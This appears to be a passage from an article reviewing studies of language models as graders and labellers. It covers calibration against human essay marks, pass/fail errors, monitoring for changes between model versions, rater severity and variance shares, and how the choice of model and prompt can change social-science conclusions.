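Most of the error remained after calibration. Some of it comes from noise in the human marks, and the rest from disagreements about particular essays, which no constant can correct.

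The remaining error has serious effects at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, these are the wrong decisions by Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges, as shares of all essays:

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| After adding a constant from 100 anchors | 10% | 16% | 26% |

Raising every mark gave passing grades to most of the essays that Nova Lite had wrongly failed, but also to weak essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

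Measured against the second rater's marks, uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays on the first ASAP task, and the first rater wrongly failed 4%.

### A monitor for new versions

Calibration also has to be repeated when the judge changes. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see a false decline of 133 marks in students' writing. If it calibrated each version on 100 human-marked essays, the false change would average −0.1 marks and be within 13 marks of zero in 95% of cases.

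The school can check whether a version has changed without using human marks, by having both versions mark the same essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. For four of the five changes, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change with 20 essays and three runs of each. The fifth, a 19-mark change in Opus, needed about 100 essays. With 20 essays, a monitor based on kappa had only a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-mark change, and it would not have shown whether marks had gone up or down.

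The school has to save the old version's marks in advance, since the provider may withdraw that version, as happened with Sonnet 4.

### Ten judges and 30 students of Chinese

Two smaller studies used essays from the same writing tasks. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two email replies in response to past questions from AP Chinese, a US exam in Chinese language and culture. Two of the exam's human raters marked all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

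*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared two human raters with ten older models. For overall marks, the models' severity ranged from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to +1.25 for Gemini 2.0, where a higher number means lower marks. The human raters were at −0.81 and −0.20, so both were more lenient than most of the models.

In ordinary marks, the average gap between ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 was 1.1 points, or 18% of the scale, which is within the 15% to 33% that Sunkavalli found on ASAP. But the two human raters differed by 7% of the scale, compared with at most 1% on ASAP. So how extreme the judges look depends a great deal on which human raters they are compared with.

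A single severity figure can also hide large differences between tasks. Jiao and colleagues describe ChatGPT 3.5 as lenient overall, but it marked one email task 0.7 points above the human average and the other 0.8 points below it. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only 30 students, but a swing of 1.5 points is large on a seven-mark scale.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed the marks of seven of the models. On the email tasks, they estimated the variance from judges' overall severity at zero and the variance from severity that changed with the task at 0.188, a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. For the two human raters, the task-dependent variance was only 0.004. This is direct evidence that judges' strictness can depend on the task when people's does not, although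 it comes from two email tasks and two people.

With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for models. The models ranged from ChatGPT 3.5 to OpenAI's o1, so the lower figure applies to raters chosen at random from models of very different ability. A panel of similar, stronger models might be more consistent.

One person and two models together gave more reliable marks than three models. On the emails, however, adding a second model to one person and one model lowered reliability, because the person's mark then counted for a third of the average instead of half.

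### A small share for the prompt

Several studies report that the wording of the grading prompt explains little of the variance. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate teaching quality from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Some prompts were basic, some asked for step-by-step reasoning and some gave extra information about the rubric. Hardy and Kim then compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year.

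The choice of prompt accounted for 2% of the variance in the squared error and the choice of model for 7%. Another 14% came from a three-way interaction, in which the effect of the prompt depended on both the model and the transcript. All the listed terms that involve the prompt, except the one mixed with noise, add up to about 24%. The prompt thus had little effect on the average error but a larger one on which lessons a model got wrong. The 95% interval for the 2% is wide, from 0% to 58%, because three prompts are too few to estimate how much prompts vary.

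*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also found that the prompting strategy had a small effect. It explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, compared with 8.7% for the judge and 5.6% for the interaction between strategy and judge. The shares varied widely by task, with the judge explaining 43.8% of the variance for summaries and 0.6% for translations.

### Why the shares are not comparable

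The share of variance due to judges' severity depends on how much everything else in the study varies. In Sunkavalli's data, severity accounts for 16.7% of the variance. If the essays had varied half as much in quality and the judges' behaviour had not changed, the share would have been about 23%. Sunkavalli sampled the essays in bands according to their human marks, and notes that a sample without bands would plausibly have varied more in quality, which would make the judges' share smaller.

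The studies also measured the variance of different things:

| Study | What varies | Share from the judge | Share from the grading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | marks for Portuguese essays | 16.7% | not varied |
| Song and colleagues, stories | marks for Chinese texts | 3.5% | not varied |
| *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* | scores on several tasks and languages | 8.7% | 1.2% |
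| Hardy and Kim | squared error in predicting pupils' learning | 7% | 2% |

Hardy and Kim analyse squared errors. Squaring removes an error's sign, so a judge that is far too strict looks the same in their analysis as one that is equally too lenient. In an analysis of the marks themselves, two such judges would account for a large share of the variance.

The shares of variation due to the judge and the prompt also depend on which judges and prompts a study includes. Including one very weak model will increase the judge's share, and a study that compares three similar prompts will find a smaller share for the prompt than one that also removes the rubric. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from seven providers and found that 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts, compared with about 60% in Sunkavalli's table. Both studies used crossed designs,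 so the gap reflects differences in the texts, the qualities measured and the models.

Comparing effects in marks is safer than comparing shares of variance, since a prompt that accounts for a small share can still move students across a pass mark.

### When the choice of judge changes a conclusion

Researchers often use judges' labels to compare two groups of texts, for example to test whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Comparing pass rates in physics and history is the same kind of comparison. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often the choice of model and prompt changes the result of such comparisons.

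Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.3% of the time. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest models' labels did so about 50% of the time, nearly as often as random labels (53%). Errors were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, where changing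 a few labels can change the conclusion.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, since each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests, each with the usual 5% rate of false positives, would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

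Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in wrong conclusions. This doesn't contradict the other results, because their statistical model explained only 15.4% of the total variance, and the only prompt features it compared were whether prompts included examples and how detailed they were. The model also included label accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt worked by making the labels more accurate, that effect was counted under accuracy rather than prompt design.

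Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. The false positive rate was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections also brought false positives down to the expected level, but the share of real differences that the tests missed then rose by up to 60 percentage points.
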